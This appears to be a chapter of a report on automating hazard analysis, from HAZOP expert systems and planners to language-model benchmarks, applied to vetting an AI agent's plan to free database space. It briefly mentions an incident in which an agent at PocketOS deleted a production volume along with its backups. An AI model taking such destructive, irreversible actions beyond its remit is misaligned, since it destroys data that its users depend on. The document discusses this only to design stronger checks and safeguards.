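A search of the records could give false confidence about the entries in the right-hand column. If the query log goes back 90 days, a report that runs once a year has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in it, so an empty log is weak evidence that nobody needs the table. Records can also be wrong, as with the nurses' delayed signatures. If a hurried employee marks a backup as tested without testing it, an agent that checks the record will wrongly conclude that the backup was tested.

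Records are sometimes more reliable than a person's understanding. At PocketOS, for example, the cloud provider's own information about the access token would probably have been a more reliable source than the founder.

An agent could approximate some of an expert's hunches. An administrator might feel that 18,400 records is too many for a clean-up to remove but be unable to explain why. If the last three clean-ups each removed about 2,000, the agent could find the same warning sign by comparing the numbers. This works only if logs of the earlier clean-ups exist and a person or the agent thinks to make the comparison.

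The agent would have to ask employees about facts that nobody has recorded. A narrow question will probably get a more useful answer than a general one about hazards. For example, "Does finance need any of these customers for the year-end accounts?" gives an employee something specific to recall. But to ask it, the agent would already need some idea of what finance does at the end of the year.

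## Expert systems and planners that tried to automate the analysis

Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to encode hazard analysts' knowledge in programs. They concentrated on HAZOP because it applies the same guide words to every part of a plant and because much of the reasoning is the same everywhere. For example, a closed valve stops the flow in any refinery. Their programs, mostly known as expert systems, used rules and cause-and-effect links that engineers wrote by hand, whereas language models learn from text. Engineers could trace a result back to the links that produced it.

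Automating HAZOP could have saved a lot of time and money. McCoy, Crawley and Chung (2004), in *An Expert User's Trial of the HAZID System for Computer-Aided HAZOP Emulation*, describe a HAZOP of an offshore oil platform that took 70 full days for the process and utilities and another 30 for drilling. They put the cost for a major project at perhaps £250,000 or more. The design also has to stay frozen until the team finishes, and this delay often matters more than the money.

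### How a deviation spreads through a graph

A typical program combines a library of equipment models with a description of one plant. A pump model lists the pump's variables (such as the flow in and the flow out), how each affects the others, what can break and what harm could follow. The plant description shows how the pumps, pipes and tanks connect, and the program connects their models in the same way.

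The result is usually a signed directed graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that a change in the first causes a change in the second. A plus sign means that both change in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they change in opposite directions. McCoy, Zhou and Chung (2006), in *State-Based Modelling in Hazard Identification*, give the example of a tank with an inflow Q₁, a liquid level L and an outflow Q₂:

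Q₁ —(+)→ L ←(−)— Q₂

If +1 stands for "high" and −1 for "low", the program can find the effect of a deviation by multiplying it by the sign of each arrow along the path:

| Deviation | Calculation | Level | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High inflow | (+1) × (+1) = +1 | High | The tank overflows |
| Low inflow | (−1) × (+1) = −1 | Low | The tank runs empty |
| High outflow | (+1) × (−1) = −1 | Low | The tank runs empty |
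| Low outflow | (−1) × (−1) = +1 | High | The tank overflows |

To find the causes of an overflow, the program follows the arrows backwards to high inflow and low outflow, and then to the faults that could produce them, such as a valve closed by mistake. In a real plant the path may cross dozens of pieces of equipment, but the calculation is the same.

Signs alone can't always determine what happens. If both flows are high, the arrow from the inflow gives +1 and the arrow from the outflow gives −1. Suppose both flows start at 10 litres a minute, then the inflow rises to 12 and the outflow to 15. The tank loses three litres a minute. If the inflow rises to 15 and the outflow to 12 instead, the tank gains three litres a minute, but the graph is the same. Liquid also flows out faster as the level rises, which adds a plus arrow from L to Q₂. The level may then settle below the brim, but a program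 without numbers still has to report a possible overflow.

The 2006 paper lists other weaknesses of signed graphs. They do not record the equipment's state, so a program uses the same model for a working valve and a jammed one. They also handle sequences of events poorly, including cases where one fault does no harm until a second one happens.

For the agent asked to free space on a database server, the equivalent graph would show "data written" increasing the disk space in use and "data deleted" reducing it. A program could correctly work out that copying the old records to the same disk makes the shortage worse. But the graph doesn't represent which records the agent deletes, or whether a good copy exists at that point. Both matter far more to the company than the amount of free space.

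### Tests against human teams

Venkatasubramanian's group at Purdue University built HAZOPExpert, which used signed graphs for 15 types of equipment. In *HAZOPExpert*, Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke (1996) tested the system on a plant that removes oil, ammonia and hydrogen sulphide from a refinery's waste water. A human team had already studied the plant, considering 135 deviations in 12 sections and recording 32 causes and 32 consequences.

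HAZOPExpert found all of them. It could also examine every pipe and vessel separately, an analysis that covered 734 deviations and took about an hour of computing. In one case it traced the effects of a low boundary between oil and water in a drum downstream to a column that the oil would foul. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues think a team would have difficulty tracing an effect that far.

The program also listed causes and consequences that the team had not. Some came from its thoroughness, but most arose because it reasoned only in terms of "high" and "low". The team had used design figures to discard effects too small to do harm, whereas the program assumed the worst case. The researchers did not count how many of the additional results were real, so the test shows how well the program covered the team's list but provides very little evidence about false alarms. HAZOPExpert also could not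 yet apply the guide words "reverse" and "other than". The researchers used "other than" for maintenance, start-up and shutdown, the kind of non-routine work involved in the Ashland and Tesoro accidents.

A European project took the same approach further with a program called AutoHAZID. In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues ran an early version on a chemical plant that already had a published human HAZOP. AutoHAZID gave about ten causes for each consequence, compared with about two in the human report. Many of the extra causes were repeats. For example, where the human report had one entry for a closed isolation valve, AutoHAZID listed each isolation valve on the line separately.

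Wakeman and colleagues then added four filters. One discards faults that make no sense for the fluid, such as a spontaneous blockage in a pipe full of clean liquid well above its freezing point. Another merges similar faults on the same line. A third removes repeated pairs of cause and consequence, and the fourth replaces repeated groups of causes with a reference to the earlier entry. In one example, the filters cut the listed causes of "no flow" into a tank from thirteen to three.

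They report that the filters lost nothing valuable, but their evidence comes from extracts from a single plant. Each filter depends on someone's judgement of what is trivial. Merging 300 identical warnings about an agent's batch copying would help a reviewer, but if the warnings were about 300 similar tables, merging them could hide the only table without a backup.

The program later became a commercial product called HAZID. Crawley, an experienced safety engineer, used the program in the 2004 trial. The test plant came from a training course, and its drawing contained deliberate errors. People had already found at least 35 errors in one part of it and knew of at least ten more in the drawing.

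HAZID ran in less than 35 seconds, though preparing the drawing took about three hours. It produced about 150 groups of causes and consequences, which filled 24 screens. The program quickly exposed a real mistake in how somebody had redrawn the pipes around a condenser. It missed leaks inside heat exchangers because one of its rules wasn't working, and it predicted excess pressure where that was not credible. Crawley found that separating important results from trivial ones took more concentration than a HAZOP meeting, but still thought the program very capable for early designs.

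McCoy and colleagues do not report how many of the deliberate errors HAZID found, which would have been the most useful figure, but their cost assumptions allow a rough comparison. They assume three hours of meetings for each major item of equipment, with six people at £40 an hour each. The plant's nine major items would then take 27 hours and cost about £6,500. An engineer who spent two minutes on each of HAZID's 150 groups would finish in five hours. This big saving is worthwhile only if HAZID has found the real problems and the engineer can recognise them, which the trial does not establish.

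### Programs that follow operating instructions

The programs most like a check on an agent's plan were designed for batch plants, where operators follow a written procedure. These programs needed more than a signed graph because they also had to track what each step had changed.

Srinivasan and Venkatasubramanian (1998), in *Automating HAZOP Analysis of Batch Chemical-Plants*, extended the Purdue work with a program called Batch HAZOPExpert, which represented the tasks and sub-tasks of a process as Petri nets. In a Petri net, tokens mark the conditions that currently hold. An action can happen only when every condition it needs has a token, and it then moves the tokens to the conditions it creates. A net for "fill the reactor" can sit inside a net for the whole batch. The program used signed graphs to describe how flows and temperatures affect each other during each task.

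The group's later system, PHASuite, used coloured Petri nets, whose tokens also carry data. According to Zhao's *Knowledge engineering framework for automated HAZOP analysis*, PHASuite could share process information and results with other software through an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate.

Palmer and Chung (2009), in *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, call PHASuite the only commercial tool for automated batch HAZOP. They object that it still needed more model-building and did not apply deviations to the operating instructions. For example, it could examine a high temperature during step 5, but not the effects of the operator skipping step 4. Palmer and Chung were developing a competing program with a company, but the omission they describe would be serious for an agent's plan.

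Petri nets also had practical problems. In 2006, McCoy and colleagues reported that even a net for making a cup of tea was complex and hard to interpret. Because a net ties actions closely to equipment states, swapping two steps can mean rebuilding it from scratch. This is a severe drawback in a HAZOP, where analysts routinely consider what happens if steps are swapped.

Their alternative, CHECKOP, takes two separate inputs, a description of the plant's equipment and a list of instructions in a fixed format, such as "charge reactor101 with reactantA from tank101 until" the reactor is 30% full. The format avoids the ambiguities of ordinary language and resembles a tool call, which has a named action and a set of inputs.

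CHECKOP carries out the instructions one at a time on its model of the plant, updating the valves, pumps and contents as it goes. If sᵢ is the state after step i and aᵢ is the action in that step, then:

sᵢ = effect(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

Before many actions, the program checks whether the state sᵢ₋₁ is suitable, and after a complex instruction it checks whether the intended result has occurred. About forty rules cover these and other errors, such as opening a valve that no later step closes, or washing a reactor without emptying it first. To apply a guide word, CHECKOP alters the list of instructions and runs the simulation again.

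Palmer and Chung demonstrate this with seven instructions for filling a reactor:

1. Open the valve on the pump's inlet.
2. Start the pump.
3. Open the valve on the pump's outlet.
4. Wait until the reactor is 30% full.
5. Close the outlet valve.
6. Stop the pump.
7. Close the inlet valve.

They made three changes, with these results:

| Change | Problems that CHECKOP reported |
|---|---|
| Leave out step 1 | The pump starts and stops with its inlet closed. The reactor stays empty. Step 7 closes a valve that is already closed. |
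| Leave out step 2 | The reactor stays empty. Step 6 stops a pump that is not running. |
| Move step 2 before step 1 | The pump starts with its inlet closed, and the next step does not open its outlet. |

An earlier prototype handled a full 26-step procedure. When it left out the step that opens the cooling-water valve, it reported that the next step could not cool the reactor and that the reactor later overheated. A job safety analysis can miss this kind of delayed consequence because it considers each step separately.

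CHECKOP had considerable limits. The 2009 version simulated only the movement of gases and liquids, so it could not predict a runaway reaction, one of the main hazards in this type of plant. It ignored equipment failures. It used only the guide words "no", "before" and "after", so it did not cover errors such as an operator stopping the wrong pump or filling the reactor to 10% instead of 30%. It also produced unnecessary warnings when two operations overlapped. Expert engineers had verified the rules, but Palmer and Chung presented only worked examples and did not compare the results with those of a human team or with accident records.

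CHECKOP also assumed that every procedure began with all valves closed and all pumps off, which is not always true in real plants. In 2006, McCoy and colleagues pointed out that a procedure may assume the reactor is clean and empty when it still contains the previous batch.

### Simulating the database plan

The same approach would suit the six-step database plan. Somebody would first have to write down what each step needs and what it changes:

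| Step | What must be true beforehand | What becomes true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables | The database is running | The agent has a list of tables by size |
| 2. Select old records | The agent has the list of tables | A list of selected records exists |
| 3. Copy them | The list exists and the archive has room | The archive contains the listed records |
| 4. Check the copy | The archive contains the listed records | The copy has passed |
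| 5. Delete the originals | The copy has passed | The originals are gone and the disk has space |
| 6. Email finance | The originals are gone | Finance has a report |

A program could then leave out each step in turn and move each step to every other position. A plan with n steps has n versions with one step missing and (n − 1)² with one step moved, so the database plan has 6 + 25 = 31 altered versions and a 100-step plan has 9,901. A program could simulate all of these quickly, but reporting the results is harder. Palmer and Chung warn that moving steps without a sensible limit could "bury the user in unwanted detail".

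Among the 31 versions, the program would catch the two deviations that seemed most important in the HAZOP. If the agent skips the check or deletes before checking, step 5 begins when the copy has not passed, and the program reports an error even if nobody thought to ask about that deviation.

The program would not detect that the agent had selected the wrong customers, because the table requires only that a list exist. An employee could add a requirement that no customer on the list has bought anything in the last seven years, which the program could test with a query, but the employee would have to think of it first. The program would also miss the archive's Sunday clean-up unless somebody had put it in the model.

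At PocketOS, the model would have needed to include the facts that the volume held production data and that deleting it would also erase the backups. With both facts, even a simple rule could have stopped the volumeDelete call. If the model had listed the volume as part of staging, the simulation would have repeated the agent's mistake and approved the call.

### Planners that write the procedure

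Other researchers had programs write the procedure, with safety as a requirement from the start. These programs, called planners, take a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects. They search for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Chemical engineers had a use for planners because starting up a plant can involve a long series of valve and pump operations in a strict order.

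In the late 1980s, Fusillo and Powers built planners that ruled out dangerous states and looked for intermediate states in which a plant could safely wait. The planners also planned purges, which clear one substance out of the equipment before another goes in. Lakshmanan and Stephanopoulos turned some safety constraints into rules about the order of operations. For instance, if two chemicals must never meet, the valves that separate them have to close before certain others open. These planners took a model of the plant and its constraints as input, so they could avoid only the dangers described in that input.

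In *Automatic Synthesizer of Operating Procedures for Chemical Plant* (1989), Tomita, Hwang and colleagues used engineers' rules of thumb to guide a search that produced a start-up sequence for part of an existing ethylene plant. But in *Planning and chemical plant operating procedure synthesis*, Aylett, Petley and colleagues thought that earlier attempts to apply AI planning in this field had solved only "toy" problems. Their own planner, CEP, ordered steps only when it had to. It also accepted "goals of prevention", which describe what must never happen during the plan.

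A goal of prevention would make a real difference in the database example. If a planner's only goal is to free disk space, the shortest plan may be a single step that deletes the old records. The company could add a rule φ for every customer record r:

φ = □(deleted(r) → archived(r))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the plan", so the rule allows a record to be missing from the server only while the archive has a good copy. To satisfy the rule, the planner must put copying and checking before deletion, so a reviewer no longer has to spot the missing steps.

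However, the rule protects only what it mentions. The planner could satisfy it by deleting the order history instead of the customer records. It could also use the archive with the Sunday clean-up, because the plan satisfies the rule on Friday and the model does not cover the weekend. An ordinary employee would find both plans absurd, but a planner can judge them only by what is in its model.

Writing that model was a large part of the work. In *Generating operating procedures for chemical process*, Aylett and colleagues (1999) applied CEP to a test rig with a double-effect evaporator, which concentrates a liquid in two stages. They had to describe the rig, its possible actions and the safety restrictions before the planner could generate a plan. The rig was more realistic than a toy problem but much smaller than a refinery.

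In *A hierarchical model-based intelligent systems framework*, Viswanathan combined planning with hazard analysis. A planner called iTOPS wrote the procedure for a batch process in four stages, from choosing the equipment to setting the final sequence. Batch HAZOPExpert then analysed the procedure and recorded the hazards it found in each operation. For the most critical hazards, numerical simulations helped find other ways to run the process that prevented them or reduced their effects. Viswanathan reports successful tests on several industrial cases.

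This arrangement is more useful to an agent than a simple refusal of a dangerous plan, because the agent learns the specific hazard and possibly a safer alternative. But the planner and the hazard analysis both described the same plant, and if they shared a wrong assumption about it, the second program would have been no more likely to detect the error than a second HAZOP team.

### Software for job safety analysis

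Construction companies had plenty of job safety analysis worksheets and safety rules, but the relevant ones could be hard to find. In 2011, Wang and Boukamp proposed ontologies that connected activities, job steps and hazards, so that a program could look up which safety rules applied to a job.

Zhang and colleagues took this further in 2015 by connecting safety knowledge to a digital model of the building. Such a program could, for instance, find a wall that needs scaffolding, look up the steps for building it and list falls among the hazards. This helps because generic worksheets may not cover that particular wall. It helps less with hazards that arise between steps or from another crew, unless somebody has described those connections too.

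Text classification required less preparation. In 2014, Chi and colleagues used it to match a new job with existing safety documents, relying on an ontology to recognise related terms. An analyst could then start from what the company had written about similar work. Similarly, an AI agent could retrieve reports of past deletions before planning a new one. In either case, the search can return only what somebody has recorded, and jobs described in similar words may differ in important ways.

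### Why companies kept holding meetings

None of this replaced the HAZOP meeting. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) reviews more than 30 years of applying automated methods, including several full-scale validation studies and many industrial projects. Taylor found that combining automated methods with manual studies made HAZOPs significantly better and gave a limited but valuable improvement in efficiency. The efficiency gain was presumably limited because people still have to prepare the input and judge the output, even when the program runs in 35 seconds.

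A program that analyses deviations can also miss errors in the detailed design, such as the overly strong spring in the refrigeration valve that Crawley described. The program would probably have used its standard model of a valve and found nothing wrong. The Purdue test could not have revealed this gap, because it compared results only for deviations in quantities such as flow and level. A program can find some drawing errors, such as the wrongly connected condenser, but that mistake was in the connections between pieces of equipment, which were part of HAZID's input.

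Similarly, a check of an agent's plan may correctly work out every consequence of a tool call from the tool's documentation and still be wrong because the documentation is inaccurate or incomplete.

Another obstacle was the work of building models. HAZID's equipment library was still fairly limited in 2004, and its developers expected engineers at the companies using it to help expand it. Those engineers were often the people whose time the program was supposed to save, and much of what they knew was hard to write down. A company with one unusual plant had little reason to model it in detail for a single study. Detailed models may be more worthwhile for agents, because millions of them can use the same database commands. A good model of what "delete" does would be useful almost everywhere, although each company would still have to supply the facts about its own archive.

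Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, similarly judged that attempts to partly automate HAZOP did not seem fully satisfactory. They also noted that HAZOP itself does not guarantee completeness, so a program that copied a team perfectly would miss whatever the team missed.

The people who built the systems had answers to some of this. *Intelligent Systems in Process Safety* argues that much of any hazard analysis is routine and common to many plants, so if a program handles that part, the team can concentrate on the complex hazards. In the 2004 trial, McCoy and colleagues wanted designers to run HAZID repeatedly while a drawing was still changing, as a supplement to the full HAZOP. They expected it to remove about half of the silly mistakes, omissions and non-issues before the team met. That figure was a forecast,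 but Taylor's experience supports the general idea of using programs alongside people.

The developers disagreed about how to handle false alarms. In 2006, McCoy and colleagues preferred reporting too many hazards to missing some, and accepted that users would have to check them all. Wakeman and colleagues gave more weight to the reader's time. They thought a program that missed some problems could still be valuable if nearly everything it reported was interesting, but that a report with one useful result in twenty would probably take more effort than it saved.

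Wakeman's position makes sense when a human team will examine the plant afterwards and might find what the program missed. If a program is the only check on an agent's plan, any hazard it misses will still be in the plan when the agent carries it out. Too many false alarms are also dangerous in that case, because employees who have dismissed nineteen false warnings may also dismiss a twentieth that is real.

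## Language models as hazard analysts

Language models avoid the main burden of the older programs, which was building a library of pumps and valves first, because they have already learned about this equipment from a great deal of text. Liang and Sin (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, describe a workflow that produces about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*). A team that spent two minutes on each row would need almost seven hours. But Liang and Sin had few industrial worksheets to compare the rows with, so we know little about how many of them are right.

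### Four models and one plant diagram

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared models' worksheets with an expert's in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, the type of drawing HAZOP teams normally work from. Without human help, the models produced worksheets dozens of pages long.

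By one measure, the models did very well. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet. This was an F1 score, which combines precision (here, how much of the model's text matches the expert's) with recall (how much of the expert's text the model reproduces):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Yet only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that they were right in substance as well as in wording.

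A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the expert writes "Valve V-101 fails closed, so cooling water stops and the reactor overheats", and a model writes the same sentence with "open" in place of "closed". Eleven of the twelve words match, so a simple word count gives an F1 score of 92%. But the model's row is wrong, because an open valve lets the water through.

HAZOP worksheets also resemble each other because they share guide words, column headings and stock phrases such as "high pressure" and "operator error". Comparing the expert's worksheet with one for an unrelated plant would show how much of the 86% comes from the format alone.

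Gemini produced the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the range, only about 13 of them would be valid, and a reviewer would have to work out which. The Llama model's worksheets cost about one cent each, so nearly all the expense of using them would be the reviewer's time. AutoHAZID's surplus entries were often repeats, which a filter could merge, but removing a plausible row that is wrong takes someone who understands the plant.

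The safeguards the models suggested were also heavily biased towards procedures, which rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. For the plan to free space on a database server, a model with the same bias might suggest reminding the agent to check the copy, which is the kind of reminder the agent at PocketOS had. Giving the agent an account that cannot delete unchecked records would be a much stronger safeguard.

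### Losing track of the system

Language models may make more errors in hazard analysis as the system gets more complicated. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3, 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. They took the questions from STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands. The simplest heater had a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer, while the others added valves and a second feedback loop.

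Something correct and useful appeared in 64% of the answers, and something incorrect appeared in 59%. Incorrect material made up about 11% of the words for the simplest heater and 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly ruled out a danger from opening the inflow valve too early, but wrongly added that the valve does not affect the water's temperature. The incoming water can cool the tank. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but a real plant is also far more complicated than a water heater.

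Later tests of language models on STPA found similar trouble keeping an analysis coherent. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM unaided. FRAM is a method for studying how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause an accident. They report in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that both models failed to use systems thinking, or reasoning about how the parts of a system affect each other, and did not follow up on their earlier answers. STPA requires both abilities because each stage builds on the one before. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation comparing ChatGPT with human learners, describes how ChatGPT left out the handbook's criteria until someone asked for them, then left them out again later in the same chat.

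People can make up for some of this. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyze the safety of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform experts if people designed the process carefully. Correcting its output can take a lot of work, though. According to Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas found that an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that GPT-4 generated.

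Dokas has since published a benchmark of language models for hazard analysis, *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026). Its results appear to have varied significantly between hazard categories, according to Siddique, who gives no figures. If so, a model could have a good average score and still handle one category badly.

A model's score also depends on the format of the test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. No model scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended ones, which are closer to an analyst's job.

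### Rating the risk

After finding a hazard, an analyst often has to rate it. The most recent large test of how well models do this is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (September 2026), who built *SAFARI*, a set of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Three of the models were American (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) and six were Chinese (MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1, two versions of Qwen3.5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4).

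In every case, a car produces drive force that it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The model first describes what could happen and who is at risk. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the levels above it run from A to D.

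The models described some parts of a hazard better than others. When the prompt contained three solved examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions plausible, which is compatible with such a low score because a worksheet can look like an expert's and still be mostly wrong.

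In one case, the engineers described a car speeding up on a downhill road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version had a straight road and no distance. The scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope either, so the engineers may have had information that the model wasn't given, which could explain at least part of the low score.

The models did worse at assigning safety levels. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1, at 0.261. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each level, so rare and dangerous levels count as much as common ones. The highest accuracy was 53%, but many of the cases are QM, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing QM often.

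Many of the errors came from judging whether someone could avoid the harm. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 kilometres an hour. The engineers considered the collision fairly easy to avoid and assigned level B. The model chose the worst rating for avoidability, which raised the level to D.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to underrate the risk. The share of level A, B and C cases they wrongly put in QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. But the reasoning helped them estimate how quickly a safeguard would have to act.

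Wu and colleagues also wrote a short set of rules for comparison. The rules rate severity highest if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base it on the difference in speed. Of the 18 combinations of nine models and two prompts, the rules beat 12 on severity and 13 on avoidability, but only 5 on the final level and none on how often the situation arises. The best model beat the rules on every measure.

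Engineers also disagree about ratings, as the two British defence contractors did. Here, two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but they had trained on the same scheme and were reviewing existing ratings, so they probably agreed more than engineers rating from scratch would.

Models do much better when the rules leave little to judgment. ISO 13849-1, the standard for machine control systems, combines three two-way choices: whether the harm is slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. Claude Opus, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner rated textbook-style hazards almost perfectly when the prompt contained these rules. Free-form step-by-step reasoning made their ratings less consistent and took two to ten times as long. The models reliably caught the rare hazards at the highest level only when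 the prompt included the rules.

These results would make sense together if the models' main weakness is judging the situation. In SAFARI, a fixed table converted judgements of severity, frequency and avoidability into a safety level, so every wrong level came from a wrong judgement about at least one of them. For the database plan, a company could write a rule that gives the highest rating to deleting the only copy of a customer record. A model could apply that rule reliably and still misjudge whether the archive copy is usable.

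### Letting ordinary code ask the questions

Code can also decide which questions the model has to answer. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, argues in *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* that simply asking for a list produces answers with an inconsistent structure. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool called Constitutional Meta-STPA that takes the structure away from the model:

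1. A person writes a short description of the system, including the commands to analyse.
2. The language model proposes the losses to prevent, the hazards, and a control structure showing who or what gives each command.
3. Ordinary code goes through every command from every controller. For each one, it creates four empty slots, one for each way in which STPA considers a command unsafe.
4. The model fills each slot with a specific unsafe command or a reason why none applies.
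5. The code creates another slot for each unsafe command, and the model fills it with a requirement that would prevent the harm.
6. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing confidence levels and unverified safety standards. If they find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send the report by email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. The engineer can always read the draft itself.

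If the control structure for the database plan lists the agent's six steps as commands, the code creates 6 × 4 = 24 slots. If the employee can also start and stop the agent, those two commands add eight more.

The tool loops through the four questions in ordinary code, which guarantees that no slot in this list is left out. The model therefore cannot drop a question partway through, as ChatGPT dropped the handbook's criteria.

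The tool does not guarantee a correct entry. For a deletion that comes too early, the model might write, "Not applicable, because step 4 checks the copy first," even though nothing forces the agent to wait for step 4. The automatic checks mostly examine the form of an answer, so they could easily miss this mistake. The tool can also fill a slot without any analysis. When DeepSeek-V3 returned eight answers that broke off early, the tool marked those slots "not applicable" and recorded the failures.

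The list of slots can also be too short, because the model drafts the control structure and the code creates slots only for what is in it. If the archive's Sunday clean-up is missing from the draft, the list has no questions about it until somebody adds the clean-up to the structure. The code then creates four slots, including one for when erasing old records would be unsafe.

Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The code makes each model go through every slot, so the difference presumably comes from how many commands each model put in the structure and how many slots it marked "not applicable". Some of the extra entries may also be trivial or wrong.

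The prompt included 21 specific instructions, such as not to invent safety standards and to make every requirement testable. These raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. A generic instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. Tetteh and colleagues wrote the marking scheme themselves, and no practising safety engineers have scored the same answers.

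*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that grounds its scenarios in incident reports from NASA's aviation safety database and gives the analyst evidence for checking them. This makes errors easier to catch, but an expert still has to review the scenarios.

### What stronger models might change

These studies may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.5 in SAFARI and Claude Opus 4.8 in Meta-STPA. None tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated their comparison using a current model, which could produce a much higher share of valid scenarios than 37%.

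Some evidence suggests that stronger models list more of what a hazard analysis should include. Tetteh and colleagues used their tool to analyse its own design, then searched the results for 29 safety principles they expected to find. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered 15. The search matched wording, so it shows that a topic came up but not whether it was analysed correctly.

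The pattern is less clear for rating risks. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4-mini on SAFARI's safety levels when both had only the solved examples, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.259 to 0.208. Better reasoning also can't supply a fact the model wasn't given, such as a slope in the road. An agent that can search the company's records has an advantage here over a model working from a single diagram.

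### How a draft could narrow the search

Most proposals for using these models have a person check the draft. Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, argues that this can be worse than having no draft at all, because it narrows what the engineer looks for. Siddique calls this the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four effects:

- **Framing.** The draft sets the terms, and hazards that don't fit them become harder to think of. A draft about a care robot might concentrate on collisions and leave out how a person with dementia would react to the robot.
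- **Attention.** Checking the listed hazards is a task with a clear end, so it takes time away from searching for others.
- **Confidence.** An engineer who thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft may doubt it and drop it.
- **Time.** Managers see that the draft took minutes and shorten the schedule.

Let *h* be the share of hazards that the engineer would find alone and *m* the share that the model finds. The engineer keeps everything the model got right, then finds some of what it missed:

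share found = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *k* × *h*

Here *k* is the fraction of the engineer's usual ability that survives the four effects. Siddique multiplies them together, with *h* = 85% and *m* = 65%:

| Effect added | Multiplier | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% |
| The draft frames the problem | 0.8 | 89% |
| Checking takes 70% of the effort | 0.3 | 72% |
| The engineer drops 30% of the hazards missing from the draft | 0.7 | 70% |
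| Managers cut the time by 40% | 0.6 | 68% |

With all four effects included, *k* is only about 10%, and the engineer finds 68% of the hazards with a draft, compared with 85% without one. For the draft not to lower that total, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards on its own. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but at 74% the formula gives a total of only 76%.

The best remedy in this model is to reverse the order, so that the engineer analyses the system first and then asks the language model to find gaps. Siddique assumes that the engineer's list constrains the language model, reducing its ability by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its valid suggestions. The total is then 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 90%.

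This comparison favours the engineer-first method because it gives the engineer the full time. With the same 40% cut in time, the engineer alone would find 51% of the hazards and the total would be about 67%, no better than starting from the draft. Reversing the order helps only if managers don't use the model as a reason to shorten the analysis.

Siddique states that the multipliers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The attention multiplier causes the largest reduction and is also the easiest to doubt. It implies that an engineer who spends 30% of the usual effort searching finds only 30% as many hazards, but people often find the obvious hazards first. The team in MacGregor's heavy oil case found fewer causes later in its meeting.

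But the conclusion can hold with less severe multipliers than Siddique's. With the same values of *h* and *m*, a draft does harm whenever *k* is below about 67%. Whether a draft does harm therefore depends on whether engineers who have read it keep at least about two-thirds of their ability to find what it left out.

### Evidence about people who review AI output

The evidence Siddique cites comes from other kinds of work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants and found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Other studies document automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation.

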